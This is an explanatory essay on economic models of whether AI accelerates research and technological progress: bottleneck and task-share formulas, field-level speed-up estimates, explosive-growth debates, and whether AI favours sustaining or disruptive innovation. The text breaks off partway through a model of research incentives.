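# Can AI speed up technological progress, and does it speed up sustaining and disruptive innovation alike?

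## What technological progress is, and what makes an innovation sustaining or disruptive

Technological progress is growth in what people can make and do with a given amount of labour, materials and equipment. Much of it now starts in research, where artificial intelligence (AI) has become a tool in two main forms. A specialised model does one scientific task. AlphaFold, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, for example, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A general language model produces text and computer code, and researchers use it to read papers, write programs, propose hypotheses and, increasingly, carry out long stretches of a project.

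Economists, engineers and students of innovation disagree about how much AI tools speed up technological progress and which kind of innovation benefits. Innovations that improve a technology in ways its makers and users already value are usually called sustaining, and those that replace the technology, or the theory behind it, are called disruptive. A tool that sped up only sustaining work could improve the next decade's products but leave the decade after with less to build on. Both disagreements are hard to follow without knowing what people count as progress, and "disruptive" has at least three meanings that writers on AI often mix.

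### How economists measure progress

The simplest measure of technological progress is labour productivity, the output an economy gets from an hour of work. It rises when technology improves, but also when firms buy more of the same machines. To isolate technology, economists subtract the part of output growth that extra labour and capital can explain. The remainder is growth in total factor productivity, the standard economy-wide measure of technological progress. It also includes the effects of other changes, such as workers moving from badly run firms to better ones.

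By these measures the recent past looks unimpressive. Edward Podolski, a finance professor at the Australian university RMIT, reports in RMIT's *Are we living through an era of extraordinary technological progress* (2025) that American labour productivity grew by 2.1% a year between 1990 and 2005, and by 1.4% a year between 2005 and 2025. In Australia the rate fell from 2.2% to 0.9%. These differences compound, so over twenty years the higher American rate would raise output per hour by about 52%, and the lower one by about 32%.

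Engineers can measure technological progress by the performance of the equipment itself. *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes*, a survey of research on innovation, gives as examples the speed of a cutting machine and the number of bits a computer processes per second. Physical measures like these change as soon as a design improves, whereas productivity statistics may take years to change. But they can't be added together, because a faster cutting machine and an aircraft with a longer range have no common unit of improvement. They also don't show whether anyone needed the improvement.

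Many studies of AI in research count papers and patents because these are much easier to measure than progress itself, which comes when something works better or costs less. But papers and patents are only intermediate products. A paper reports a result that may never be used, and a patent gives its owner rights over an invention that may never be manufactured. Podolski's research group used a language-processing model to sort more than 11 million American patents, filed over 55 years, by how new their content was. The total number of patents grew exponentially, while the number of inventions that the model classed as radical or pioneering has been roughly flat since the early 2000s. Sorting by text is a rough method, since a patent can use new vocabulary without describing a new machine. Still, the result illustrates the danger of using counts to measure progress. If AI doubled the number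 of papers a laboratory published, that would be a sign of faster progress only if about the same share of them led to improvements.

### Why steady progress takes more and more researchers

The best-known finding about the rate of progress concerns its price. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a piece of accounting:

economic growth = research productivity × effective number of researchers

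Research productivity is the progress obtained per unit of research effort. For a whole economy, it equals the growth rate of total factor productivity divided by the effective number of researchers. The effective number is spending on research and development divided by the average earnings of graduates, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Many models of economic growth had assumed that research productivity stays constant, so that a fixed number of researchers can keep an economy growing at a fixed percentage for ever.

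Computer chips make a good test because their output has grown so regularly. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, a growth rate of around 35% a year that held fairly steady from 1971. In an earlier version of the paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) added up research spending at 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment, then converted it into effective researchers. The total was 18 times as large in 2014 as in 1971. Since the growth rate was the same, research productivity had fallen to an eighteenth of its starting level, which is a fall of 6.8% a year, or a halving about every ten years.

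Every version of the count gives a decline, but its size depends on whose research is included. A narrow count, which weights each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, gives a fall by a factor of 8, and a broad count gives 26. Missing the spending of early firms that later disappeared would make the decline look steeper than it was, so the economists looked for such firms.

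Bloom and colleagues' finding that ideas are getting harder to find holds only under their definition of an idea as something that raises performance by a constant percentage. Under that definition, going from two thousand transistors to four thousand counts the same as going from two billion to four billion. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the count by about three million. Measured in transistors added, each researcher at the end of the period achieved vastly more than one at the start. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Percentages are the right unit for their purpose, since living standards also grow in percentages.

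They found the same pattern elsewhere. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for reductions in deaths from cancer and heart disease. For the American economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s and research productivity fell by a factor of 41. The economy-wide figure shows that new fields have not offset the declines within existing ones. Inventions such as steam power, electricity, the semiconductor and gene editing have kept growth going, but sustaining it has taken more and more research.

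A country cannot multiply its researchers by 23 every few generations, and if research productivity keeps falling while the supply of researchers levels off, growth has to slow. AI could help by making each researcher more productive or by acting as additional researchers. Nelson, Olugbade and colleagues (2025) note in *Can Artificial Intelligence Accelerate Technological Progress?* that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a club of mostly rich countries, has presented AI as a remedy for a slowdown in science. However, this accounting does not show what kind of progress the extra effort would produce.

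### Disruption in markets

The most popular meaning of "disruptive" comes from *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), by Harvard Business School professor Clayton Christensen. He wanted to know why well-managed companies lose their markets, and he began by studying makers of computer disk drives. According to *Disruptive Innovation*, a history of the theory by Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018), established firms usually led when a new drive was better at what customers already wanted, such as storage capacity. When a new drive offered something else, such as small size and ruggedness, but did no better on capacity, newcomers led and the established firms struggled.

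An established firm can lose its market through a series of sensible decisions. It improves its product for its most demanding customers, because they pay the most. In time the product exceeds what ordinary customers need, and some people cannot afford it. A newcomer sells these neglected people something simpler and usually cheaper. The established firm sees little profit in serving them, so it does not compete for them. The newcomer then improves its product until mainstream customers find it good enough and switch. *What Is Disruptive Innovation?* (Christensen, Raynor and McDonald, 2015) uses photocopiers as an example. Xerox sold large machines to large corporations, while school librarians made do with carbon paper. In the late 1970s challengers began selling personal copiers to such small customers, then gradually moved into Xerox's own market.

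A sustaining innovation, on this account, makes a good product better in the eyes of a firm's existing customers. Christensen and colleagues include major breakthroughs as well as the fifth blade on a razor. They classify an innovation by how it reaches the market, so they consider Uber, the ride-hailing company, mostly a sustaining innovation because it began by offering a better service to people who already took taxis. *Beyond Disruption*, from the business-strategy site Stratechery, objects that this badly undersells what Uber did to the taxi trade. The objection is fair as a description of the damage, but Christensen's term describes a product's route to market, not the damage it does.

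Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh made the most damaging criticism, by testing the theory on its own examples. For MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015) they consulted experts on 77 cases that Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor had presented as disruptions. They looked for four elements in each:

- the established firms had been steadily improving their products;
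- the improvements had overshot what customers needed;
- the firms had been capable of responding to the newcomer;
- the firms floundered as a result.

Only seven of the 77 cases, or 9%, had all four. Overshooting was the least common, and the experts thought it absent in 60 cases. Computer animation, for instance, replaced hand-drawn animation because drawing by hand cost too much, and nobody thought the drawings had become better than audiences wanted. The theory also produced some poor forecasts. In 2003 Christensen and Raynor expected ultrasound to displace X-ray imaging, but better X-ray methods and magnetic resonance imaging confined ultrasound to specialised uses such as prenatal care.

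Defenders replied in the same journal, in *Debating Disruptive Innovation*, by Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman. Martin Bienenstock, a lawyer, called the 9% meaningless. He argued that Christensen had offered a test for which inferior products will take a leader's customers, and had never tried to explain every reason for a firm's decline. Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere of IE Business School added that the theory has more than four elements and that 79 experts are too few for 77 industries.

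Bienenstock has a point about requiring all four elements at once. The result on overshooting is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on the other three, and overshooting is supposed to explain why customers at the cheap end of a market accept a worse product. (It matters less where the newcomer sells to people who had no product before.) The 2018 history by Christensen and colleagues reports forecasts for six industries, four of which matched later events. It also describes an exercise in which business students guessed which of Intel's internal ventures would survive, and guessed better after a short lesson in the theory. The history acknowledges that the sample was small and that survival is a crude stand-in for market leadership. There is thus thin evidence that the theory has some predictive power, and the pattern it describes is probably rarer than the theory's popularity suggests,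 but the definition is usable however well the theory predicts and however common the pattern is.

When people call AI disruptive in this sense, they can confuse whether AI is a disruptive product with whether it helps people invent other disruptive things. Ojomo (2025), in *Why AI is different and what disruptive innovation theory predicts*, expects AI products to follow the classic disruptive path, in which organisations adopt them for minor tasks first, then for core work as the products improve. That may well happen, but the forecast is only about AI as a product.

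### Disruption in technology and in citations

Fifteen years before Christensen's book, the economist Giovanni Dosi drew a distinction based on knowledge rather than customers in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982). He took the word "paradigm" from Thomas Kuhn's history of science, in which scientists work for long periods within a shared theory and occasionally replace it, and he argued that engineers do something similar. *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development* (Cimoli and Dosi, 1995) gives a technological paradigm three components: a body of knowledge, some of it unwritten know-how; shared ideas about how to do things and how to improve them; and, usually, a basic model of the product, which engineers go on modifying. Engineers can describe modifications to an aircraft, for example, by characteristics such as speed, range and take-off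 weight.

A trajectory is the path of improvement that a paradigm makes possible. Learning along it is local, in that engineers mostly explore techniques close to those they already use, and cumulative, in that each solution builds on earlier ones. One improvement also creates the next problem. If engineers make a machine tool run faster, they need harder cutting materials, which in turn require changes to other parts of the machine. Prices and demand somewhat influence the direction of improvement, but Cimoli and Dosi argue that the underlying knowledge keeps it within fairly narrow limits even when prices change a lot. A sharp change of direction normally requires a new paradigm.

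In the paradigm sense, a sustaining innovation improves an existing theory or technology, and a disruptive innovation replaces the theory or technology on which earlier work was built. From here on, "disruptive" has this meaning unless labeled otherwise. This sense suits questions about research better than the market sense does, because it also applies to a theorem or a new alloy that nobody has tried to sell. However, it can be hard to apply because paradigms nest inside one another. For example, chip makers have changed the materials and shape of the transistor more than once. Each change looks like a replacement to a specialist in transistor design, but like another point on a smooth line to an economist who plots transistor counts. Two people can agree on every fact about an invention and still classify it differently, so claims that AI has or has not produced a disruptive result depend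 partly on the level of detail the speaker considers.

Nobody can judge millions of papers by hand, so the citation sense of "disruptive" relies on the disruption index, or CD index, a number between −1 and 1 that a computer can work out from reference lists. A paper scores high if later papers cite it without citing the sources it built on, as though it had made them unnecessary, and low if later papers cite it along with those sources. But the index measures how authors cite, and they have many reasons for citing one paper and leaving out another. A convenient piece of software or a well-written summary could replace its predecessors in reference lists without overturning anything in them.

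An innovation can be disruptive in one sense but not the other. The transistor was disruptive in the paradigm sense no matter who used it, because it replaced the vacuum tube and much of what engineers knew about designing with tubes. In the market sense, it was disruptive only for some firms. The American electronics company RCA put transistors into the markets it already served with vacuum tubes, where they were a sustaining innovation. Sony put them into cheap pocket radios for teenagers, who had not bought radios before, and later used the improved technology to challenge RCA in televisions. Discount department stores are a standard example of market disruption, since they entered at the low-priced end of retailing and took customers from traditional stores, but they needed hardly any new technology.

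"Incremental" and "radical" describe the size of a step, while "sustaining" and "disruptive" describe its relation to what came before. Incremental steps are often sustaining and radical ones disruptive, but a very large step can leave a paradigm intact. The management scholars Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson allowed for this in 1986 by dividing technological breakthroughs into those that strengthen existing firms' skills and those that make such skills worthless.

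The other pair comes from the organisation theorist James March, who in 1991 distinguished exploitation, or refining what an organisation already knows how to do, from exploration, or searching for something new. His terms describe activities, whereas the others describe results, and exploration often finds nothing. March argued that exploitation brings benefits sooner and more reliably, so organisations that learn from experience drift towards it, even when this harms them in the long run. A tool that made exploitation even easier might strengthen that drift without anyone intending it.

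### Four views of what AI will do

The debate about AI and progress contains four main positions, and they do not all answer the same question.

The most optimistic view is that AI will speed up everything. Ojomo states its premise, that intelligence is an input to every other technology. If machines can supply intelligence cheaply, there is no obvious reason why the gains should be limited to existing paradigms.

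People who stress bottlenecks reply that research has other inputs, and that the steps AI does not speed up, the bottlenecks, limit the speed of the whole. A chemist with a thousand promising molecules from an AI system still has to find out which are safe in patients, and that takes years. On this view, AI speeds up research, but by much less than it speeds up the individual tasks it helps with. Someone who accepts this claim about the rate of progress could still expect either sustaining or disruptive innovation to gain more.

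One claim about the kind of progress AI will bring is that it will speed up mainly sustaining work. The reasoning is that AI systems learn from existing data and theory, so they should do best where both are plentiful, while new paradigms tend to begin where they are scarce. Nelson and colleagues, who use "sustaining" and "disruptive" in Dosi's sense, reached a similar view after interviewing 32 American researchers who use AI in manufacturing and materials science.

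Finally, some people think the answer changes as AI becomes more capable. Every study of AI in research describes the systems available at the time, and a limit found in a model that only fits curves to data may not apply to one that plans and runs its own experiments. Someone who thinks this can accept all the evidence for the sustaining view and still expect disruptive work to speed up later. Any single study would struggle to refute this position, but a limit that persists from one generation of models to the next would count against it.

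## Economic models of how much AI can speed up research

How much AI can speed up research depends on how much of the work it can do and on what happens to the rest. Economists have built models that turn this into arithmetic. The models concern only the rate of progress: a refinement of an old technology and a new technology that replaces it count the same if they raise output by the same amount. (Economists use other models to study which kind of research AI encourages.)

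### The idea production function

Most of these models start from an equation for how research adds to knowledge, which economists call the idea production function:

new knowledge per year = ω × S × A^φ

S is the number of researchers, and ω (omega) is how productive they are. A is the stock of existing knowledge, and φ (phi) describes how that stock affects new discoveries. If φ is above zero, past discoveries make new ones easier, as when physicists build an instrument that biologists can use. If φ is below zero, new discoveries take longer because researchers have already made the easy ones.

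Paul Romer, whose 1990 paper made this kind of equation standard, set φ at 1. Research productivity then stays constant, and doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. In 1995 Charles Jones objected that rich countries had been adding researchers for decades without growing any faster, so φ had to be below 1. When it is, research productivity, which equals ω × A^(φ−1), falls as knowledge accumulates. This fits Bloom and colleagues' finding that research productivity keeps falling.

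If AI doubled ω overnight, growth would double permanently in Romer's version. In Jones's version, it would double at first and then gradually fall back towards its old rate, because each further percentage gain in knowledge would be harder to achieve. With φ at zero and a steadily growing research workforce, knowledge would end up at twice the level it would otherwise have reached, but would grow no faster than it would have without the doubling. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, use Romer's version, so the gains they derive are permanent by assumption. But they are cautious about the size of the gains, and would call a rise in growth from 2% to 4% a year transformational.

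AI raises S if it acts as additional researchers, and ω if it makes the existing ones more productive. Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern stressed the second possibility when they described AI as a possible "method of invention", a tool that helps people invent other things. Unlike a better engine, which raises output in the industries that use engines, a better method of invention makes every field that uses it improve faster, so even a small gain can add up to a lot over decades.

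In practice, AI usually takes over some of a researcher's tasks rather than replacing the researcher entirely, but the equation does not model individual tasks.

### Tasks done in sequence

The simplest way to add them is to imagine a project whose steps follow one another. If AI does a share s of the work, measured by the time it used to take, and does it k times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

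Suppose programming and data analysis take up 50 weeks of a 100-week project. If AI did those steps ten times as fast, the project would take 55 weeks, making it 1.8 times as fast overall. If AI did them instantly, the project would take 50 weeks, only five fewer, making it twice as fast. If AI could do nine-tenths of the work, the project would be 5.3 times as fast if AI did that work ten times as fast, and 10 times as fast if AI did it instantly.

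Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine. The gains from increasing AI's share of the work start small and become very large. Raising the share from 50% to 55% lifts the maximum speed-up from 2 times to 2.2 times, whereas raising it from 90% to 95% lifts the maximum from 10 times to 20 times. So if AI did more and more of research for a long time without much visible effect on progress, that would not be evidence that the effect will stay small.

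The formula also assumes that researchers would keep doing the same steps in the same amounts, but they probably wouldn't. If analysis became free, a sensible laboratory would do more of it and spend the savings on the steps that were still slow.

### Benjamin Jones's model of a research budget

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones (no relation to Charles Jones) allows for this by asking how a laboratory with a fixed budget should divide its money as AI improves. He starts from the idea production function but replaces the number of researchers with an average of the output at every research task. People can do all the tasks, while machines, which include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI, can do some of them. The laboratory uses a machine wherever it gives more output per dollar than a person.

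AI's effect then depends heavily on the kind of average. Suppose a project has two equally important tasks, each with an output of 1, and AI raises one of them to 100. The ordinary average rises to 50.5. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two numbers multiplied together, rises to 10. The harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low values, rises only to 1.98, and it stays below 2 however much AI raises the first task's output. Jones uses a parameter θ (theta) to select the average. A value of 1 gives the ordinary average, 0 the geometric mean and −1 the harmonic mean. The lower θ is, the stronger the bottlenecks, and at minus infinity only the task with the lowest output counts.

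His general formula for the immediate effect of better AI is

speed-up = [ρ(1 − m) + λ^(−b) × m × (1 − ρ(1 − γ))/γ]^(−1/b), with b = θ/(θ − 1)

where

- m is the share of research spending that goes on machines at the start;
- γ (gamma) is the share of tasks that machines do at the start;
- ρ (rho) is the fraction of people's tasks that people still do afterwards;
- λ (lambda) is the multiple by which machines become more productive.

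The first term in the square brackets is the work that people still do, and the second is the work of machines, which do more tasks than before but each more cheaply.

In his examples, Jones sets m to a third, because wages make up about two-thirds of research spending in American and international statistics. He sets γ to a half and θ to −1, which makes b a half and the outer exponent −2. If AI takes over 80% of the tasks people do and machines become ten times as productive, the first term is 0.13 and the second is 0.19. Their sum, 0.32, raised to the power −2, gives a speed-up of nearly 10. Jones treats a tenfold speed-up as the threshold for "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes growth as much as the industrial revolution did.

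If machines become infinitely productive, the second term vanishes and only the work left to people limits the speed-up. The table gives the resulting speed-ups for three strengths of bottleneck. The middle column includes Jones's results of 2.25, 4 and 225, and the other figures follow from the same formula.

| Share of people's tasks that AI takes over | θ = −1/2 | θ = −1 | θ = minus infinity |
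|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 25% | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 50% | 27 | 9 | 3 |
| 90% | 3,375 | 225 | 15 |

In the top row, machines infinitely good at everything machines already do would only about double the rate of progress when θ is −1. If AI could improve just half of the machines' tasks, because the others need telescopes or centrifuges, progress would be 1.44 times as fast. In this model, making AI better at its present tasks has limited value, and most of the potential speed-up comes from widening the range of tasks it can do. But a wider range is not enough by itself. If machines took over every task but were no better at the new ones than at their present ones, progress would again be 2.25 times as fast, and if they were barely worth using in the first place, it would be no faster.

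With the same shares, the sequential formula would give 1.5 for the top row. Jones's figure of 2.25 is 1.5 times 1.5. The first factor comes from the machine tasks no longer causing delays, and the second from the laboratory putting the money it saves into the human tasks. The second gain depends on whether money can speed up the remaining work. A laboratory can hire more technicians and run more experiments at once, but it can't finish a five-year patient trial in one year by hiring five times as many doctors. For work like that, the right-hand column is probably a better guide than the middle one.

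The columns differ enormously once AI does most of the work, so a figure like 225 is an illustration of the mathematics, not a forecast. Jones's evidence for a θ of about −1 comes from a 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found that it was below zero in all of them and about −1 in the typical field. But the study compared teams with different people, not different machines, so it provides only indirect evidence about AI.

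Jones's historical argument is easier to check. Economists often need to invert very large matrices, which a computer can do in a minute but would take a person a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. Similarly, AlphaFold greatly improved one step of drug design, but the whole process still takes years. These examples are good evidence that bottlenecks exist, but weaker evidence about an AI system that takes over many different tasks, because Jones's own formula gives large speed-ups in that case.

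The list of tasks may also change. In a commentary on the paper, Bronwyn Hall looked at particle physics, where computers vastly improved some central tasks while people kept doing a large share of the important work. One reason may be that new tools create new work for people, such as deciding which of a million simulated collisions deserve attention. The formula uses a fixed list of tasks, so it will overstate the speed-up wherever new tools create such work.

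Jones would like people who test AI systems to measure these quantities field by field. Most tests report the percentage of questions a system gets right. This is an ordinary average, so it doesn't account for bottlenecks. That is reasonable for an exam, but one mistake in the design of a rocket can ruin everything else, so a system that gets 95% of the steps right may be much less useful than you would expect from its score.

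### Why better guesses need more testing

Economists of AI discuss testing more than any other bottleneck. Agrawal and colleagues divide research into asking questions, having ideas, designing candidates and testing them. They treat most of this work as a search through huge numbers of combinations. A chemist, for instance, can combine atoms into far more molecules than anyone will ever make. AI helps by predicting which combinations are likely to work.

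The same three economists modelled this as prioritised search in a 2024 paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*. A researcher has a long list of candidates, and each test costs money. A prediction method, which may be a theory, a hunch or an AI system, gives each candidate a probability of success. The researcher tests the candidates in order, starting with the most promising, and stops after a success or when the expected benefit of another test no longer covers its cost. If a success is worth a million dollars and a test costs ten thousand, it makes sense to continue until the next candidate's chance of success is below 1%. Better predictions move good candidates towards the top of the list, which makes success more likely and the search shorter.

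A hypothetical example shows how the gains from better predictions diminish. Suppose ten of a thousand molecules would work as a drug, and a laboratory can test one a week. If it tests them in random order, it needs about 91 tests, on average, to find the first one that works. An AI system whose top suggestions are right a tenth of the time cuts this to about ten tests, saving 81 weeks. A perfect system needs only one test, which saves nine more weeks. If trials in patients then take another 200 weeks, the whole project takes 291 weeks without AI, 210 with the first system and 201 with the perfect one.

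A laboratory that wants many discoveries rather than one faces a similar limit. It cannot confirm more good molecules than it can test, so once most of the AI's suggestions are right, further progress requires more or faster testing. The main practical lesson of the 2024 model is that the gains from AI may not appear unless someone also invests in testing capacity. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues report in *AI in Science* (2026) that scientists are already seeing larger backlogs of untested hypotheses.

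The model applies best where the researcher knows what a candidate looks like and what counts as success, as in a search for a better battery material. It fits a search for a new theory less well, because part of the difficulty is working out what the candidates are. Agrawal and colleagues allow for this by giving human judgment a lasting role, especially where data are scarce. They expect judgment to remain hard for AI for perhaps ten years, but they assume this rather than derive it from the model. If AI acquired good judgment sooner, their conclusions about the need for people would change, but tests would still be needed.

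### How the speed-up could differ between fields

Fields differ in how much physical work they need, so the same AI system should help some much more than others. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic quantified this in *How scientists use Claude*, whose lead authors are Johannes Hermle, Benjamin Jones and Lukas Althoff. Claude is Anthropic's general language model.

To divide research into tasks, the economists used SciNet, a dataset Althoff had built with Cristian Alamos. According to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, SciNet covers 318 specialities and 7,262 tasks, and includes estimates of how many hours a year researchers spend on each task. A language model generated the list, and SciNet's makers checked it against several thousand papers and a collection of laboratory protocols. The economists then combined the tasks with a language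 model's ratings of what AI can do and with an economic model of research.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), a news report on the study, gives the results for two scenarios. In the first, everyone adopts AI with its present abilities, and research budgets stay the same. Output rises by a factor of 1.96 in computer science, 2.02 in statistics and 1.41 in chemistry. In the second, AI does all the non-physical work in research. Output rises by a factor of 15 to 16 in fields such as computer science and statistics, but only three to four in biology, chemistry and materials science, where researchers spend about 40% of their time on physical work.

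The study's laboratory estimate of a three- to fourfold speedup falls between the results of two simpler formulas. If people still did the physical 40% of the work and AI did the rest instantly, the sequential formula would give a speedup of 2.5 times. Benjamin Jones's formula with θ at −1 would give 6.25 times, if physical work also took 40% of the money. Automated laboratories could raise the study's estimate, since its scenario assumes that people still do the physical work.

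The figure for computer science is more doubtful because the study does not fully count the cost of equipment and materials, and much of computer science, including AI research, needs expensive computing time. A group that produced fifteen times as many ideas for training AI systems would need far more computers to test them. The study also leaves out the quality of the hypotheses, so fifteen times the output could include a lot of unneeded work. Anthropic, which sells the product in question, presents the numbers as scenarios that depend on assumptions, and nobody has observed gains of this size across a whole field.

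### Whether growth could explode despite bottlenecks

The same disagreement about bottlenecks is behind a larger dispute over economic growth. Some economists think AI could make growth "explosive", meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. The extreme case is a singularity, in which a model's output becomes infinite at a finite date. Nobody expects infinite output in reality, but such a model predicts extremely fast growth until something outside the model stops it.

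Even forecasts that don't involve a singularity differ widely. Agrawal and colleagues contrast two economists' work from 2024. Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.55% over ten years, while Charles Jones considered growth of perhaps 10% a year as a thought experiment. Acemoglu looked at AI doing tasks in ordinary production and left out its effects on science because he thought large effects there unlikely within a decade. Jones was considering AI that produces ideas.

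The argument that AI could cause explosive growth rests on a feedback loop. If machines could do all research, a richer economy could afford more machines, which would produce more ideas and make the economy richer still. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set out conditions under which this could produce a singularity in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They also explained what might prevent it, drawing on William Baumol's observation that activities with slow productivity growth take up a growing share of an economy's spending. Farming became so productive that it now employs few people in rich countries, and further improvements add little to total output. If AI did the same to research and office work, growth would come to depend on whatever AI could not do.

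Charles Jones now calls this the problem of weak links. In a 2026 paper, he calculates that if AI did all cognitive work, roughly a third of the American economy, with unlimited productivity, output would rise by only 50%. This follows from the sequential formula when a third of the work takes no time, since 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5. However, the calculation assumes the other two-thirds of the economy stays the same, and unlimited cognitive work would presumably include designing better robots.

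Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) do let automation spread. In their model, as Agrawal and colleagues summarise it, growth eventually accelerates, but slowly. Output is 4% above its previous path after twenty years and 19% above it after forty, or about 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year in the first twenty years and 0.7 in the next twenty. The acceleration is slow because people still do some of the tasks, those tasks improve slowly, and the other tasks can't make up for them.

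Benjamin Jones adds that bottlenecks limit progress both within each field of research and across the economy. Tenfold progress in software would not bring tenfold growth if medicine and construction hardly changed. He also points out that a modest acceleration in productivity growth, from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, would raise living standards nearly 50-fold in 150 years rather than about 15-fold.

By contrast, Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) present a model in which a singularity is possible despite bottlenecks, provided that automation advances fast enough. The limit set by a bottleneck depends on the share of the work that people still do, and that share can keep falling.

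A simplified version of Benjamin Jones's equation, which is neither side's own model, shows how this works. With θ at −1, a fixed budget and machines that do their tasks almost for free, the rate of progress is proportional to

Z^φ / h²

where Z is the level of technology and h is the share of tasks left to people. If h stays put and φ is below 1, the growth rate falls as technology improves, however brilliant the machines are. Now suppose that better technology makes it easier to automate more tasks, so that h shrinks in proportion to 1/Z^a. The rate of progress is then proportional to Z^(φ + 2a), and there is a singularity whenever φ + 2a is greater than 1. With φ at zero, this happens if people's share of the tasks more than halves each time technology improves fourfold. With φ at −1, which means that ideas get harder to find much faster, the share has to more than halve each time technology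 doubles.

So the two sides can agree that bottlenecks are strong and still disagree about an explosion, because they disagree about how fast the work left to people shrinks and whether progress makes it shrink faster. The weak-links view would be right in the long run if this work could not shrink below some minimum share. If people always had to do even 2% of research tasks, because of law, physical limits or a wish to keep control, h could not fall below 0.02 and no singularity would occur. Even so, progress could become hundreds of times faster as h fell to that minimum, so the weak-links argument is more convincing against a singularity than against very fast growth.

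Earlier machines took generations to spread through the economy, which suggests that automation by AI will also be slow. But AI helps design its successors more than earlier machines did, and the evidence on this from inside AI companies is recent. Automation may also not advance smoothly. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) describes an argument by Alex Imas and co-authors that AI will have gradual effects while it only gets better at individual tasks, but could have abrupt effects once AI agents can coordinate their work within a firm. Their argument concerns jobs, wages and the size of firms, but research also needs coordination. If AI did every separate task in a laboratory but a person still had to fit the results together, in these models that one slow task could hold up all the others.

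## Economic models of which kind of research AI encourages

Bottleneck models cover only how fast research goes. AI can also change what researchers choose to work on, by making some projects easier or more rewarding than others. Several economists have modelled the choice between safe projects close to existing knowledge and riskier ones further away. Their models measure a project's distance from existing knowledge, which is not the same as disruption in the paradigm sense.

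### New ideas as combinations of old ones

In a 1998 paper, the economist Martin Weitzman described innovation as combining existing ideas, much as plant breeders cross two varieties to get a third. Thomas Edison, for example, said he thought of electric lighting for homes by combining his light bulb with the networks that already supplied gas. Each success also gives later researchers one more idea to combine.

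The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas. Ten ideas allow 1,024 selections, twenty allow about a million, and thirty allow about a billion. On this view, the world is unlikely to run out of possible inventions, but most combinations are worthless, and the good ones get harder to find as the total grows.

Recombinant distance is how dissimilar the combined ideas are. In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) give the example of image-sharpening algorithms that astronomers used to correct the Hubble Space Telescope's first blurred pictures and that doctors later adopted for early screening. They also cite older studies that show why distance is a poor proxy for disruption. Fleming (2001) found that unfamiliar combinations led to less useful inventions on average, but with more variation, which leaves room for both failures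 and breakthroughs. Kaplan and Vakili (2015) found that patents that started new topics tended to come from combining closely related knowledge, while broader combinations were associated with economic value. If Kaplan and Vakili are right, a tool that led people to combine more distant ideas could make inventions more valuable without producing more new fields.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl argue in *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (2019) that AI widens the search through combinations of ideas. In their model, the world has A ideas, but one researcher can use only A^φ of them, where φ is between 0 and 1. If φ is a half and the world has 100 ideas, a researcher can use 10, which allow 1,024 combinations. If the world has 400 ideas, the researcher can use 20, which allow about a million. The number of combinations to search grows about a thousandfold, even though the researcher's share of all knowledge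 halves.

AI could help with both problems. Tools that find relevant papers raise φ, which permanently raises economic growth in this model. In the simplest version, long-run economic growth equals population growth divided by 1 − φ, so if the population grows 1% a year, raising φ from 0.5 to 0.6 would lift growth from 2% to 2.5%. Tools that predict which combinations will work bring only a temporary gain, because the three economists assume that the number of combinations eventually becomes too large for any method of prediction. Without that assumption, even a small lasting advantage in prediction would make growth accelerate without limit.

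The model counts discoveries without sorting them by kind, but it implies a way that AI could lead to discoveries further from existing designs. Researchers often start from something that works and change one part at a time. If a design consists of ten yes-or-no choices, changing one choice gives only ten of the 1,023 possible alternatives. An AI system that could predict the quality of all 1,023 would reveal good designs that nobody would reach by small changes. Whether researchers would pursue those designs depends on what they would gain.

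### Filling gaps and moving the frontier

*A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) extends Christoph Carnehl and Johannes Schneider's model of scientists' incentives. In this model, questions are points on a line, and neighbouring questions tend to have similar answers. The line might represent doses of a drug. If researchers know the effects of 10 mg and 50 mg, they can make a reasonable guess about 30 mg, but a guess about 100 mg is much less reliable. Testing 30 mg deepens knowledge, and testing 100 mg expands it.

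The model measures uncertainty as the variance of the best guess. In a gap of length X between two known points, the variance at distance d from the nearer point is d(X − d)/X, which is zero at the known points and highest, at X/4, in the middle. Beyond the last known point, the variance equals the distance from that point and keeps growing, because there is no known point on the far side to limit it.

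Decision-makers, such as doctors, act on a guess only if its variance is below a threshold, q. Scientists earn rewards in proportion to how much their discoveries improve decisions. For a discovery at distance d beyond the frontier, the improvement is

value = d − d²/(6q)

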